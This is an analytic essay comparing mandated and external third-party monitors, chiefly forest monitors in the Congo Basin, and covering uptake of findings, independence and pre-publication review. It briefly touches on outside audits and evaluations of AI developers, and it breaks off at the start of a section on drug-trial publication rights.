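# Mandated and voluntary third-party monitoring: uptake of findings, independence, and audits of AI developers

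## Kinds of monitor, and what uptake and independence mean

In third-party monitoring, an outside body examines a government, company or agency (the monitored party) and reports what it finds. For example, inspectors visit prisons, auditors go through a ministry's accounts, environmental groups follow timber from the forest to the port, and research organisations test artificial intelligence (AI) models before companies release them. Some monitors have a formal right to do their work under an agreement or a law. Others have no such right and publish what they can find out without asking permission.

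A formal right to monitor opens sites and files to the monitor and usually brings an official audience for the findings. But the monitored party often grants this right itself, and may then control the monitor's access, contract or pay. A comparison of mandated and voluntary monitoring therefore has to cover both uptake (what the monitored party or an enforcer does with a finding) and independence (how free the monitor is to reach and publish one). "Uptake", "independence" and "mandate" are all hard to define precisely.

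### Three kinds of monitor

A mandated monitor has a formal right to do its work, and an external monitor does not. The terms come from forestry. *Independent Monitoring* (2013), Resource Extraction Monitoring's manual for civil society groups in the Congo Basin, distinguishes monitors that have negotiated a memorandum of understanding with the government from those that have not. Mandated monitors also differ in whether their rights come from a contract or a statute, which are very different things to rely on.

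An agreement-based monitor gets its rights from a contract or memorandum with the monitored party. In the Republic of Congo, Resource Extraction Monitoring and two partner organisations served as the official independent monitor of forest law enforcement from 2009 to 2013. A memorandum for this kind of work gives the monitor access to logging sites, sawmills, ports and ministry departments, and to documents such as logging authorisations and proof that a company has paid its taxes.

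A statutory monitor gets its rights from a law that the monitored party cannot cancel. One example is HM Chief Inspector of Prisons, who inspects prisons in England and Wales. HMI Prisons' *Sanctions protocol* (2024) traces the inspectorate's duties mainly to section 5A of the Prison Act 1952, and the Ministry of Justice's framework document for the inspectorate (2025) describes the post as a statutory Crown appointment. Ministers could ask Parliament to repeal the section, but they cannot end inspections by declining to renew a contract.

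An external monitor has no formal mandate. In 2012 the non-governmental organisation Brainforest and two partners reported on forestry illegalities in Gabon. One of their findings, which Resource Extraction Monitoring quotes, was that Gabonese law set no time frame for monitoring by the forest administration. Anyone could have found that gap by reading the legal texts, without being given access to a site.

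These labels describe a particular piece of work, since the same organisation can hold a memorandum in one country and work without one in another. Some arrangements are hybrids. A law may require a company to hire an auditor but let the company choose the auditor and negotiate the terms, so that many of the auditor's rights come from the contract rather than the law.

### Monitoring, auditing and evaluation

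A mandated or external monitor may attempt monitoring, auditing or evaluation. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) describes monitoring as the continuing, systematic collection of data to show managers and others how far work has progressed. An audit is an independent, systematic check meant to document and improve how an organisation manages risk and controls itself. An evaluation is a judgement on the design, implementation and results of a project or policy. In a prison, someone who records every month how many hours inmates spend outside their cells is monitoring. Someone who checks the prison's records against the rules is auditing, and someone who assesses whether the education programme helped the inmates is evaluating.

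The OECD also calls an evaluation "external" whenever people outside the funding and implementing organisations carry it out. By that definition, the prison inspector and the official forest monitor are external too. The comparison depends on the narrower sense, in which an external monitor is one without a mandate.

The terms differ again in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. It defines verification as confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. It defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party, which gives others assurance that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. So an outsider who measures how well a model writes malicious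 code has evaluated the model, but without a claim or a standard to check the result against, this is not an audit. Outsiders who do any of this work are still monitors in a broad sense, because they examine and report on someone else's conduct or products.

### Two meanings of "voluntary"

Monitoring can be voluntary for the monitor, as when Brainforest worked without a mandate. It can also be voluntary for the monitored party, if it admits a monitor without being legally required to. A monitor admitted this way may still have a mandate.

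When an AI developer voluntarily signs an agreement with an outside evaluator, for example, the evaluator holds an agreement-based mandate, consisting of whatever rights the agreement contains. Those rights may be few. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, says that it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Describing this only as "voluntary monitoring" would put METR in the same class as Brainforest, which had no privileged access and no confidential information to protect.

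Monitored parties also vary in how freely they accept monitoring. Resource Extraction Monitoring observes that international initiatives, such as the European Union's programme against illegal timber, often give governments an incentive to support a monitor. A government that signs a memorandum out of concern for its timber exports is legally free to refuse, but has less freedom in practice.

### What a mandate contains

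A mandate is a set of rights, and a monitor can hold some without the others. The six most important are access, choice of what to examine, publication, a response from the monitored party, security of tenure, and funding.

National audit offices have the most developed list of conditions for independence. Their international organisation, INTOSAI, adopted one declaration in Lima in 1977 and another in Mexico City in 2007. INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration, Mexico Declaration* prints the two together. Under these declarations, an audit office should have direct and unrestricted access to the documents it needs. It should choose its own audit topics, free from direction by the legislature or the executive, and decide the content and normally the timing of its reports. Its head should serve a long fixed term, with a removal process that does not depend on the executive. It should manage its own budget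 and be able to appeal to the legislature if the money runs short. Under the Lima text, audited organisations must also comment on findings within a set period and indicate what measures they have taken, though they do not have to agree with the findings.

This is an ideal, and INTOSAI concedes in the Mexico text that no audit office meets all of the text's detailed provisions. *Making SAI independence a reality*, a review of audit offices in the Commonwealth, describes laws that leave some public bodies outside the auditor's access rights and laws that limit the types of audit an office may do. Some offices have difficulty reporting to the public, and others cannot check whether anyone carried out their recommendations.

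The rights can be granted separately, but they depend on one another. The IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) notes that an office with a broad remit may lack the money to use it, and that publication may bring little benefit where no mechanism exists to follow up recommendations. Counting a monitor's formal rights can therefore overstate what it can do.

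A strong mandate does not necessarily take away a monitor's editorial freedom, that is, its power to decide what it publishes, in what words and when. The British prisons inspectorate has a statutory basis, and the UK Government stated in its reply to the United Nations subcommittee on the prevention of torture that the inspectorate publishes in its own name, with content and timing solely at the Chief Inspector's discretion. This is the monitored party describing its own monitor, so it shows what the rules are but not how they work under pressure. The subcommittee had asked for a transparent process of selection and appointment, which is a separate matter from editorial control.

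Publication rights also differ between inspectors in the same country. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration is likewise independent of government, but his reports go before Parliament, as HMI Prisons (2026) notes in a memorandum between the two inspectorates. Mandate and editorial freedom are therefore better treated as separate variables than as opposite ends of one scale.

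### Uptake as a sequence

Uptake has at least five steps. The monitored party receives a recommendation, answers it, accepts it and acts on it, and then somebody verifies the change. A government can therefore accept most of a report's recommendations and still do very little about them.

In an invented example, a monitor sends a mining ministry 20 recommendations. Two go to an office that has closed, and no one at the ministry ever reads them. The ministry answers 15 of the other 18 in writing, accepting 12 and rejecting three. Over the next year it acts on eight of the 12. The monitor then returns and can inspect only six of those eight. It confirms five of the changes and finds that the sixth was written down but not put into practice.

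| Step | Recommendations | Share of all 20 | Share of the step before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Received | 18 | 90% | 90% |
| Answered | 15 | 75% | 83% |
| Accepted | 12 | 60% | 80% |
| Acted on | 8 | 40% | 67% |
| Verified | 5 | 25% | 63% |

A reported uptake rate means little unless the reader knows which step it counts and what the denominator is. The ministry can truthfully say that it accepted 80% of the recommendations it answered, and the monitor can truthfully say that it has confirmed change on 25% of the recommendations it made. Someone who wants to praise the ministry's follow-through can also truthfully say that five of the six changes inspected, or 83%, were real.

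The verified figure depends on the monitor's access as well as the ministry's conduct. Two of the eight changes were not inspected, so the true number of completed changes is between five and seven, or 25% to 35% of the 20. An external monitor that cannot get back in to inspect will tend to report fewer verified changes than a mandated one, even if the monitored party did exactly the same things. A duty to respond could raise the second row to 100% without changing any of the rows below it.

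Cases do not always follow this order either. A ministry may ignore a letter and quietly fix the problem, or publicly reject a recommendation and adopt it two years later under another name. Records that start from written replies miss such cases.

Even a verified change shows only that the monitored party did something, not that the change improved anything or that the monitor caused it. The OECD defines attribution as a causal link between an observed change and a particular intervention, and adds that the intervention need not be the only cause. That is a sensible standard for monitors because their findings usually coincide with press coverage, donor pressure, and officials who already wanted the change. It still requires some reason to think that the finding contributed.

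### Financial, operational and editorial independence

Independence also has three parts. A monitor is financially independent to the extent that the monitored party cannot use money to influence it. Operational independence depends on who decides what the monitor examines and how, who picks its staff, and who can dismiss its head. Editorial independence is the editorial freedom described above.

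A monitor can have one kind of independence and lack another. The Ministry of Justice's framework document for HM Chief Inspector of Probation (2025) says that the ministry funds the inspector, who examines a service for which the ministry is responsible. The inspector nonetheless has the final say on the inspection programme and issues press notices in the inspectorate's own name. This looks like financial dependence combined with operational and editorial independence. But the document also asks the inspector to take the approved funding and the ministry's strategic aims into account when settling the programme, so the funding can still influence the work.

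A constitution or terms of appointment can protect a monitor from dismissal. The Lima Declaration calls for a country's constitution to set out the procedure for removing senior auditors. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman is protected by terms of appointment (Ministry of Justice, 2024). Neither the minister nor the ministry's top official may dismiss the ombudsman except in limited circumstances, and neither side can change the terms alone. A monitor can also keep its editorial independence while letting officials comment on drafts. Officials may point out factual errors in the ombudsman's draft reports, but the ombudsman decides what to change, if anything, according to the ombudsman's framework document (Ministry of Justice, 2025).

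External monitors also need funding, and their donors may have views of their own. The European Commission and the British aid ministry financed the forest manual that defines external monitoring. Neither was the monitored party, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a monitor that depends on grants may still come to study what its donors care about.

When comparing mandated and external monitors, it is better to record access among the rights in the mandate and keep "independence" for freedom from pressure. The OECD understandably includes full access to information in its definition of an independent evaluation, since a monitor that sees only what the monitored party chooses to show is hardly free of that party. But mandates confer access, so counting it as part of independence would make mandated monitors more independent by definition, however they behave.

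### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that a mandate gives a monitor more access and influence but also gives the monitored party ways to put pressure on the monitor. That party can withdraw access it has granted, let a contract it has signed lapse, or write into the contract a review right, which is a right to see the report before publication.

People in both forestry and AI take the danger seriously. Resource Extraction Monitoring advises monitors to obtain guarantees of their autonomy when they sign a memorandum. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they come from people who do such work or want more of it done.

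If the hypothesis is right, mandated monitors should get more answers and more verified changes than external ones, and agreement-based monitors should show more signs of pressure, such as late reports or missing passages, than statutory ones. It would count against the hypothesis if external monitors obtained verified changes just as often, or if monitors with secure tenure and their own budgets softened their reports as much as those on short contracts.

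Comparing two uptake rates is not enough to test this. Governments that sign memoranda may already be willing to act, or may have a trade agreement at stake, and either would raise uptake regardless of what the monitor did. The two kinds of monitor also tend to examine different issues. Resource Extraction Monitoring links mandated work to compliance with forestry regulations, and external work to the social and environmental commitments of companies and governments. Suspending a logging permit may take one signature, while settling a community's land claim can take years, so part of any gap in uptake may come from the issues examined rather than the mandate.

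## Forest monitors with and without a government agreement

Mandated and external monitors have both worked in the forests of the Congo Basin, watching the same industry and, in some countries, the same ministry. The monitor is usually a non-governmental organisation (NGO), usually funded by foreign donors. It watches both the logging companies and the forest ministry that is supposed to catch them when they break the law.

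Much of a forest monitor's work consists of checking a logging company's records against the timber it has cut. In the Republic of Congo, a company has to enter every felled tree in a field document, with its species and dimensions, and send each lorry out with a waybill. Resource Extraction Monitoring (REM) explains in its manual how to check these records against the stumps in the forest and the logs at the sawmill. Unrecorded stumps suggest that the company is avoiding tax on felled timber. Stumps outside the permitted area, allowing 15 metres for GPS error, suggest illegal felling. A monitor without a mandate may find the stumps but not have access to the field document.

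Forest monitors cannot punish anyone, with or without a government agreement. Only an official can issue the statement of offence that opens a case, so monitors have to persuade the ministry, which they also monitor, to act.

### Cambodia and Cameroon

The term "independent forest monitoring" dates from 1999, when the Cambodian government appointed Global Witness, a British NGO that investigates links between natural resources, conflict and corruption, to check official reporting of forest crime. *Independent Forest Monitoring in the Congo Basin*, a 2022 World Resources Institute (WRI) working paper by Vallée, Moukouri and colleagues, describes the project, relying on a 2005 review by Brown and Luttrell. Global Witness documented serious offences and exposed weak government action, including collusion with illegal loggers. The government grew less willing to respond to the findings, so Global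 Witness did more advocacy, which made the government less willing still. Relations broke down completely, and the government suspended the project in 2003.

Global Witness' *A Guide to Independent Forest Monitoring* (2005) gives a milder account, in which the programme ran for nearly four years before passing to another organisation. Both accounts can be true, since a government can remove one monitor and continue the programme with another.

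Cameroon came next, after Transparency International had ranked it last in its 1999 corruption index and donors had formally asked for a monitor. The government appointed Global Witness in May 2001. The group's first investigations uncovered illegal logging that had cost the state an estimated $38 million, and relations soured again. This time the two sides negotiated at length over a memorandum of understanding, which set out what the monitor could see, what it would do and how its reports would be made public. European donors and the World Bank jointly funded the project, and the World Bank also attached aid conditions to it.

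The memorandum did not end the friction. Global Witness was also campaigning on oil and diamonds elsewhere, unrelated to its forest reports, and Vallée and colleagues write that the Cameroonian government regularly accused it of spying and threatened to cancel the project. A monitor can therefore keep editorial freedom over its mandated work and still come under pressure for what it publishes on other subjects. Checking only for late reports or missing passages would not reveal this pressure.

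In 2003 several key staff and consultants from the Cameroon project founded Resource Extraction Monitoring (REM), which did only mandated monitoring. The government appointed REM to replace Global Witness in 2005. Some of the same people then monitored the same forests for the same ministry, but their new employer did not campaign. REM later recommended this approach, saying that advocacy may endanger a monitor's objectivity and independence, though other NGOs are free to use the monitor's findings in their own campaigns.

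In replacing the earlier monitor, REM may have found a sensible division of labour, in which one organisation establishes facts and others publicise them. Or the government may have exchanged a troublesome monitor for a quieter one. REM does not seem to have been especially timid in Cameroon. By its own account, its work led to the suspension of 14 small logging permits in 2008 and to a committee that examined how much timber holders of such permits had cut, to help recover unpaid tax. But Vallée and colleagues do not compare the tone or severity of the two organisations' reports, a comparison that would settle the question.

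REM monitored forests in Cameroon until 2009. The Belgian company AGRECO and a Cameroonian NGO took over from 2010 to 2012 with European Union money, and mandated monitoring stopped in 2013. Since then, only external monitors have worked there, notably the NGO Forêts et Développement Rural (FODER).

### What the agreements grant

Vallée and colleagues compared 11 agreements by checking them for 15 provisions, most of which concern access, follow-up, publication or help for the ministry. Seven monitoring organisations signed the agreements between 2001 and 2017 in Cameroon, Gabon, the Republic of Congo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and the Central African Republic. Some of the documents were ministerial orders and others were only terms of reference, which are less binding.

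The access provisions cover logging documents, joint missions with the ministry, and investigations that need neither the ministry's prior approval nor its participation. They also include a permanent "mission order", the official paper that authorises trips to the forest. Global Witness describes countries where enforcement officers must request a new order from the minister for each field trip, through a chain of superiors. With a permanent order, a monitor can leave when it likes instead of applying for each trip, which may delay it and tells the ministry that it is coming.

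The follow-up provisions let the monitor see documents on past offences and attend the meetings about them. The publication provisions set up a committee to review reports, and they limit how long the ministry can take to approve or comment on them. The remaining provisions have the monitor support the ministry with technical advice, training or money.

Vallée and colleagues would include every provision in an ideal memorandum except, possibly, financial support. Global Witness warns more firmly that direct material support to the enforcement agency undermines the separation between the monitor and those it observes. In practice, monitors often help pay for joint missions with officials. Experiments on auditor pay study the opposite case, in which the monitored party pays the monitor, but a monitor that pays for a ministry's fieldwork also has an awkward relationship to protect.

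The list is an imperfect measure of what monitors could do. According to the paper, a monitor may have had rights in practice that its agreement did not mention. An agreement that grants extensive rights may also reflect a cooperative ministry as much as a skilful negotiator.

### The reading committee

A forest ministry can influence a mandated monitor's reports mainly through the reading committee, which has to approve them before publication.

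1. The monitor visits a site, alone or with ministry inspectors, and drafts a report with observations and recommendations.
2. It shares the draft with the ministry.
3. The ministry arranges a meeting of the committee, on which it sits. Global Witness recommends that donors, companies and civil society have seats too, and Resource Extraction Monitoring also advises getting donors appointed as members.
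4. The monitor presents the report, and the members comment on it.
5. If the government disagrees with the monitor, its opinion goes into the report as a note added to the existing text. The committee can then approve the report.
6. The monitor publishes.

On paper, the fifth step lets the ministry show every reader its objection but not force the monitor to remove the finding. This is fairly favorable to the monitor, and readers who see both versions may learn more than those who see only the monitor's.

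The third step is the weak point, because a ministry that dislikes a report can stall it without objecting, simply by not holding the meeting. Vallée and colleagues name delays in organising these meetings as one form of political resistance. A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence. For thematic analyses (reports on general trends and problems), Vallée and colleagues list a provision that sets a deadline for the ministry's comments, followed by automatic publication. For mission reports, which name particular companies and sites, they list a deadline for approval but do not mention automatic publication.

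Monitors have reasons to agree to these terms. Resource Extraction Monitoring argues that when a ministry validates recommendations, it signals that it means to follow them up. A ministry that has approved a finding will also find it harder to call it false later. This matters because companies and agencies tend to fight back when a report names them, and Vallée and colleagues think that a single mistake can ruin the credibility a monitor has spent years building.

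The ministry had its own reasons to favor the committee. In a foreword to the Global Witness guide, the Inspector General of Cameroon's forest ministry admits that some staff had colluded with loggers and that this had biased earlier inspection reports. He calls the observer's presence, together with a strategy in which the committee plays a key role, a guarantee of objectivity. The ministry was therefore reviewing reports that might describe its own staff's collusion.

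External monitors do not go through the committee, but they can still face pressure to stay silent. Vallée and colleagues report several instances in which monitors complained that someone had urged them to keep reports confidential to protect their organisations and employees from retaliation. The researchers do not say whether these monitors had mandates.

### How the WRI study measured results

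The figures come from 469 mission reports published between 2001 and 2020. The Field Legality Advisory Group (FLAG), a Cameroonian association, gathered the reports that were available online in June 2020. It found 482 and dropped 13 because they were missing, corrupted or not about logging. It then entered each observation on its own line in a spreadsheet, along with the monitor, the company, the recommendation and any measure that an official had taken.

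Vallée and colleagues attribute the reports to 11 organisations, counting REM three times because it worked in three countries. Cameroon accounts for 346 of the 482 reports, or 72%. Mandated monitors wrote 354 of the 469 analysed reports, or about three quarters. These monitors were Global Witness, REM, AGRECO and REM's mandated successors in the Republic of Congo and the DRC.

Two of the paper's four authors work for forest-monitoring organisations, one as director of REM and the other at FLAG. They know the work first-hand but have some interest in making it look worthwhile. However, the paper's uptake figures reflect poorly on monitors both with and without a government agreement, so the authors do not seem to have hidden bad news.

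### Coverage and delay

Forest management units are one of Cameroon's main types of logging title. Mandated monitors visited an average of 14% of active units a year between 2007 and 2013, while external monitors visited an average of 2.5% a year between 2015 and 2020. If monitors picked units at random, each unit would be visited on average about once every seven years at the higher rate and once every 40 years at the lower one.

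Vallée and colleagues find the gap unsurprising, because it is harder to get into a logging site without an official mandate. A mandate seems to have made high coverage possible without guaranteeing it, since coverage also varied a great deal under mandates. Cameroon had a mandated monitor in 2008, 2009 and 2012, but for another type of title, the "sale of standing volume", monitors visited none in the first two of those years and 61% in 2012.

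External monitors published faster than mandated monitors. Among the 142 reports FLAG found that gave both a mission date and a publication date, 96% of external monitors' reports appeared within four months of the mission, compared with 66% of mandated monitors' reports. Another 24% of the mandated monitors' reports took six months or more.

The approval process is a likely cause of the delay, and the paper attributes part of the delay to political resistance. It also cites the time that monitors need to analyse data and write. Mandated monitors may have more documents to work through, so some of the delay may result from better access rather than pressure. However, the sample probably understates the committee's power, because a report that a committee blocked permanently has no publication date and cannot appear in the figures.

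A delay in publication matters less to a ministry that sent inspectors on the mission or received the draft, because it already knows what the monitor found and could act immediately. Villagers, timber buyers and other NGOs have to wait for the published report. Small logging permits usually last about a year, so a report that takes six months may come out after much of the timber has gone.

### Why 8% and 76% are not rival estimates

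Only 8% of the recommendations in the 469 reports came with any mention of action by the government or a company. Vallée and colleagues caution that this figure misses actions that went unreported or came after publication, and they treat it as a rough indication of uptake within one to eight months of a mission. FLAG also left out monitors' annual and thematic reports, which contained follow-ups on earlier offences and sanctions. The share of recommendations that led to action is therefore probably higher than 8%, but nobody knows by how much.

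The authors do not split the 8% by type of monitor, so it cannot show whether mandated or external monitors did better.

We can estimate rough upper limits by assuming that mandated monitors made about three quarters of the recommendations, in line with their share of the reports. If every recorded action had followed one of their recommendations, their rate would be only about 11%. If every recorded action had instead followed a recommendation in the other quarter of the reports, the rate for that quarter would be about 33%. On this assumption, recorded uptake was low for mandated monitors, but could have been anywhere up to about a third for the rest. The assumption could be wrong, since some organisations may write many more recommendations per report than others.

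FLAG's spreadsheet lists both the monitor and the measures taken, so it should allow a proper split between mandated and voluntary monitors. However, a report published seven months after a mission can include actions taken too late for a report published after two months, so the mandated monitors' slower publication would make their findings appear to be acted on more often.

The reported figure for external monitors is much higher. Several of them in Cameroon, including FODER, work under a common quality system known by its French initials, SNOIE, which gained ISO certification in 2018. FODER and the Centre for International Development and Training (CIDT) at the University of Wolverhampton reported that authorities responded to 76% of SNOIE's denunciations in 2019 and 2020. Vallée and colleagues quote the claim without checking it. The 76% and 8% figures measure different things, so the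 gap between them does not show that monitors do better without a mandate.

| | The 8% | The 76% |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A report mentions an action | Authorities responded |
| Out of what | All recommendations | Denunciations |
| Where and when | Five countries, 2001–2020 | Cameroon, 2019–2020 |
| Type of monitor | Mandated and external | External |
| Who produced it | FLAG, from the monitors' own reports | FODER and CIDT |

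A denunciation alleges a particular offence, such as unauthorised logging at a named site, and officials can respond to it with a letter or a visit. Many recommendations require more than that. In the WRI study, 67% of recommendations concerned law enforcement or the handling of cases, where, in the study's view, monitors have very little leverage. A response is also an early step in the uptake sequence, well before a verified change.

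FODER and CIDT, which produced the 76% figure, are not neutral judges. FODER belongs to the network that the figure describes, and CIDT wrote the final report of the EU-funded project that paid for much external monitoring in those years. Their claim has some support, since they list timber seizures, suspended permits, legal proceedings and sanctions against ministry staff among the results. But they do not give the number of denunciations or the share that ended in each of these ways.

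A later review, *Governing Independent Forest Monitoring from Theory to Empirical Evidence* (Mbzibain, Nyirenda and colleagues, 2023), is more pessimistic about both types of monitor. It says that sanctions and enforcement following monitors' recommendations remain extremely low across the Congo Basin. In the DRC, according to the review, the mandated monitor achieved little because the government did not take its recommendations seriously. The review also says SNOIE has "reportedly" led to more joint missions, fines and sanctions. All of this evidence is consistent with authorities responding to most complaints but seldom imposing serious penalties.

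### What individual cases add

Individual successes suggest that mandated and external monitors get results in different ways, as Resource Extraction Monitoring expects. It says a mandated monitor works through the ministry that has validated its recommendations, while an external monitor relies on campaigns, lobbying and public opinion to shift the balance of power.

In Gabon, the external monitor Brainforest used monitoring reports to take logging companies to court. It won, and the court ordered the companies to pay communities the $215,970 they owed for 2014 to 2018, according to Mbzibain and colleagues. In the Republic of Congo, the mandated monitor, CAGDF, calculated what every forestry company in the country owed, which required access to the state's accounts. It found that the government had failed to collect up to $13 million in taxes, about half of what was due, and later observed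 officials making a considerable effort to collect more. CAGDF's sum is far larger than Brainforest's, but it is a debt the monitor identified rather than one a court ordered companies to pay.

The same problem affects comparisons within Cameroon. Vallée and colleagues credit mandated monitoring with a fine of nearly €4 million against one logging company, Société Forestière Hazim, in 2002. They credit external monitoring with helping the ministry collect about $125,000 in fees and taxes between 2016 and 2019. The $125,000 is money the ministry received, but the €4 million is the amount of the fine imposed, and fines in this sector often go unpaid. Their account of the Hazim case is also slightly imprecise. They say that mandated monitoring led the ministry to suspend the company in 2000, but by their own chronology only scoping missions were under way that year, before Global Witness was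 appointed.

Arrests, like recommendations, often lead to no further action, even when a monitor does its job well. In Gabon, the NGO Conservation Justice tracked 25 arrests for forest crime, 15 of which followed directly from its project. Nine of the 25 led to a case, and the penalties were mild. Offenders across the region can often avoid court by negotiating a private settlement with the forest ministry, and they may pay much less than the value of the damage they did.

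Some effects of monitoring do not show up as uptake of recommendations. Global Witness claims that enforcement in Cameroon improved significantly during its four years as monitor there, without any major increase in resources. By its account, the ministry already had the means to enforce the law but did not use them until Global Witness arrived. It says officers then began making regular field visits, and after three years were issuing statements of offence without the monitor having to persuade them. Global Witness is praising its own work here, and the Inspector General's foreword supports only the claim that inspections had resumed. If Global Witness is right, a count of recommendations misses one of the main benefits of a mandate, which is that officials behave differently when a monitor is with them.

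### How much better would external monitors have to do?

If every visited unit yields the same number of findings, whichever kind of monitor goes there, the number of findings that lead to action is proportional to the share of units visited times the uptake per finding. The coverage figures differ by a factor of 5.6 (14 divided by 2.5), so external monitors would need 5.6 times the uptake per finding to make up for their lower coverage.

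In a hypothetical group of 100 logging units, with 10 findings in each unit visited, mandated monitors would produce 140 findings a year and external monitors would produce 25. If officials acted on 8% of the mandated findings (the overall figure, used here only for illustration), that would make about 11 actions. Officials would need to act on about 45% of the external monitors' findings to match this. If officials acted on more than 18% of the mandated findings, external monitors could not match the number of actions even if officials acted on all of their findings.

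The required ratio depends heavily on the assumption that external and mandated monitors find equally many offences per visit. External monitors can choose their targets. The SNOIE network and Rainforest Foundation UK built a system through which villagers report suspected illegal logging in real time, and free satellite alerts can show where forest has just disappeared. If such tips led external monitors to twice as many offences per visit, the required ratio would fall to 2.8. Mandated monitors can inspect the field documents and may find frauds that leave no trace in the forest, which would raise the ratio.

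Findings also differ in importance. In the DRC, the mandated monitor's observations fed into a 2018 ministerial order that clarified what logging companies owe to local communities. One such order may matter more than many reports of unmarked logs. External monitors in Cameroon can cite a similar result, a joint ministerial order of December 2020 on the use of legal wood in public procurement. Coverage of logging units is a poor measure of either achievement.

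### Period, money and country

A more basic problem with the 5.6 is that mandated and external monitors did not work in Cameroon at the same time. The figures for mandated monitoring stop in 2013 and those for external monitoring start in 2015, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain part of the difference.

Lack of money is the most likely explanation for the lower coverage. Vallée and colleagues attribute it to the lack of a mandate, whereas Mbzibain and colleagues write that civil society has struggled to monitor Cameroon's forests since 2013 largely because it lacks resources, and also because few organisations do the work. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Coverage by external monitors rose from 2017 with an EU-funded project called Citizen Voices for Change, and fell in 2020 when the project ended and the COVID-19 pandemic began. In the DRC,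 a single field mission from the capital costs about $20,000. If money explains most of the gap, a donor could close much of it without a memorandum. The published figures do not relate coverage to spending, so it is hard to say how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

International NGOs and a European company did much of the mandated monitoring in Cameroon, while local NGOs on short grants did the external monitoring. In the early years, the World Bank's aid conditions also supported the mandated monitors. Comparing the two periods therefore partly means comparing these organisations and the pressure donors were putting on the government.

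Uptake also depends on the country. The Republic of Congo's government was the first to ask for a mandated monitor rather than merely accept one, so higher uptake there might be due more to its willingness than to the mandate. WRI could not extend its coverage comparison beyond Cameroon because no reliable count of logging titles exists for the other four countries.

A fairer test looks feasible, because Mbzibain and colleagues report that mandated and external monitors now operate alongside each other in the region. Researchers could compare the two kinds in one country that has both, such as the DRC, over the same years and on the same types of finding, and record what each mission cost. They would need to follow each finding for longer than eight months.

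### Monitors that are partly mandated

The boundary between mandated and external monitors has also blurred. The WRI study counts FODER as an external monitor, yet FODER has signed a memorandum with the Cameroonian government. The memorandum encourages the two sides to share information and sets a procedure for publishing reports, including review by a technical and ethics committee. Mandated monitors usually have a memorandum and a review committee too, but FODER's committee has a different composition from theirs, and its memorandum covers more than its monitoring.

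FODER and its partners wrote 64 of the reports that FLAG analysed, compared with Brainforest's six, so they probably account for many of the external reports that appeared on time. If some of those reports went through FODER's committee, ministry control of the review meeting may delay publication more than review itself does. This is uncertain because the study does not separate the reports that FODER published before its memorandum from those it published afterwards.

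Monitors can also combine the two approaches by working together. The DRC's mandated monitor set up a network of provincial organisations, RENOI, partly because a local group can reach a remote site more cheaply than a team from Kinshasa. In April 2019 the network held a press conference about forest management in Équateur Province. The publicity, which is the external monitor's usual tool, helped bring about a joint mission by the mandated monitor and ministry inspectors.

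In 2020, the Centre for Environment and Development in Cameroon published a report on the country's timber trade with Vietnam, jointly with the Environmental Investigation Agency, an international NGO. Vallée and colleagues recommend such partnerships because an organisation based abroad can publish findings on corruption that local staff could not safely publish. Global Witness lost its monitoring role in Cameroon after campaigning and monitoring under the same name. Splitting the two jobs between organisations may avoid this, provided the government does not hold the monitor responsible for what its partners say.

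The Republic of Congo has gone furthest in giving monitoring a legal basis. Its forest law of July 2020 provides for an independent monitor from national civil society, which carries out field missions alone or with officials and regularly produces reports and recommendations. That should make the role harder to abolish than one based on a memorandum. But the monitor needs government recognition, so the ministry may still have a say in who does the job. The law also does not oblige any agency to act on the findings.

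## Comment, redaction and veto before publication

The forest ministries of the Congo Basin reviewed a mandated monitor's reports through the reading committee, which had to approve them. Some monitored parties have much less control, perhaps two weeks to point out mistakes, while others have more, including ownership of the evidence on which the report depends.

### From factual comment to ownership of the data

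A hypothetical case shows how the rights differ. An inspector drafts a report stating that a chemical factory released a solvent into a river on nine days in March and that the manager knew.

Under a right of factual comment, the company reads the draft and points out errors, and the inspector decides what to change. If the draft reports nine days of polluting discharge and the company can show that it released only rinse water on one of them, the inspector changes nine to eight. The correction protects the company from a false accusation and keeps the inspector from making one. But the company may also send 40 objections, only two of them valid, and an inspector who is tired of arguing may weaken a finding by replacing "knew" with "may have been aware". Readers cannot see this happen unless the inspector also publishes the company's comments or the first draft.

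A deadline for comments mainly protects the inspector. If the company has 20 working days to comment and the inspector may publish on the 21st, the company cannot delay publication by staying silent. A right to comment by a deadline is therefore arguably weaker than a right to comment without one, so long as publication follows automatically. The deadline can still be too short for a company that needs a laboratory result to rebut a finding. Readers can check for delay if the report gives the dates of the inspection and the draft, but they still cannot see what the comments changed.

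A stronger right lets the company redact passages in listed categories, such as personal data, trade secrets or security details. Outside evaluators have accepted redaction terms at Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose the factory's owner claims that the solvent's name is a trade secret. Readers then learn that something went into the river but not how poisonous it was, and the two sides may spend weeks arguing over whether the name is a secret. It matters a lot who settles that argument and whether the report marks the redaction, for example with a black bar, so that readers know something is missing.

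If the company has to approve the text, it can keep out anything it wants without citing a category or giving a reason. It can agree to sign only if the inspector takes the manager out of the report, or it can ignore the inspector's emails. An inspector who knows this may leave the manager out from the start, and comparing the first draft with the last might then not reveal the veto's effect. If the report is never published, readers will notice only if they know that the inspection took place.

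A company that owns the data, here the readings from its flow meters, hardly needs a veto, because the inspector needs its permission to publish the readings, share them with another expert or return to them a year later. Ownership can protect customers' records and measurements that were expensive to collect. But even when the report truthfully states that the inspector had the final say over the text, readers may never learn what the inspector was unable to see.

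### Publication rights in drug trials

Clinical trials are a rare case where private terms can be compared with what readers were told. A drug company that starts a trial usually needs hospital doctors to run it, and the protocol, the plan sent to an ethics committee beforehand, often states who may publish the results. These doctors are outsiders examining the company's product, though not its conduct, on terms that the company largely writes.

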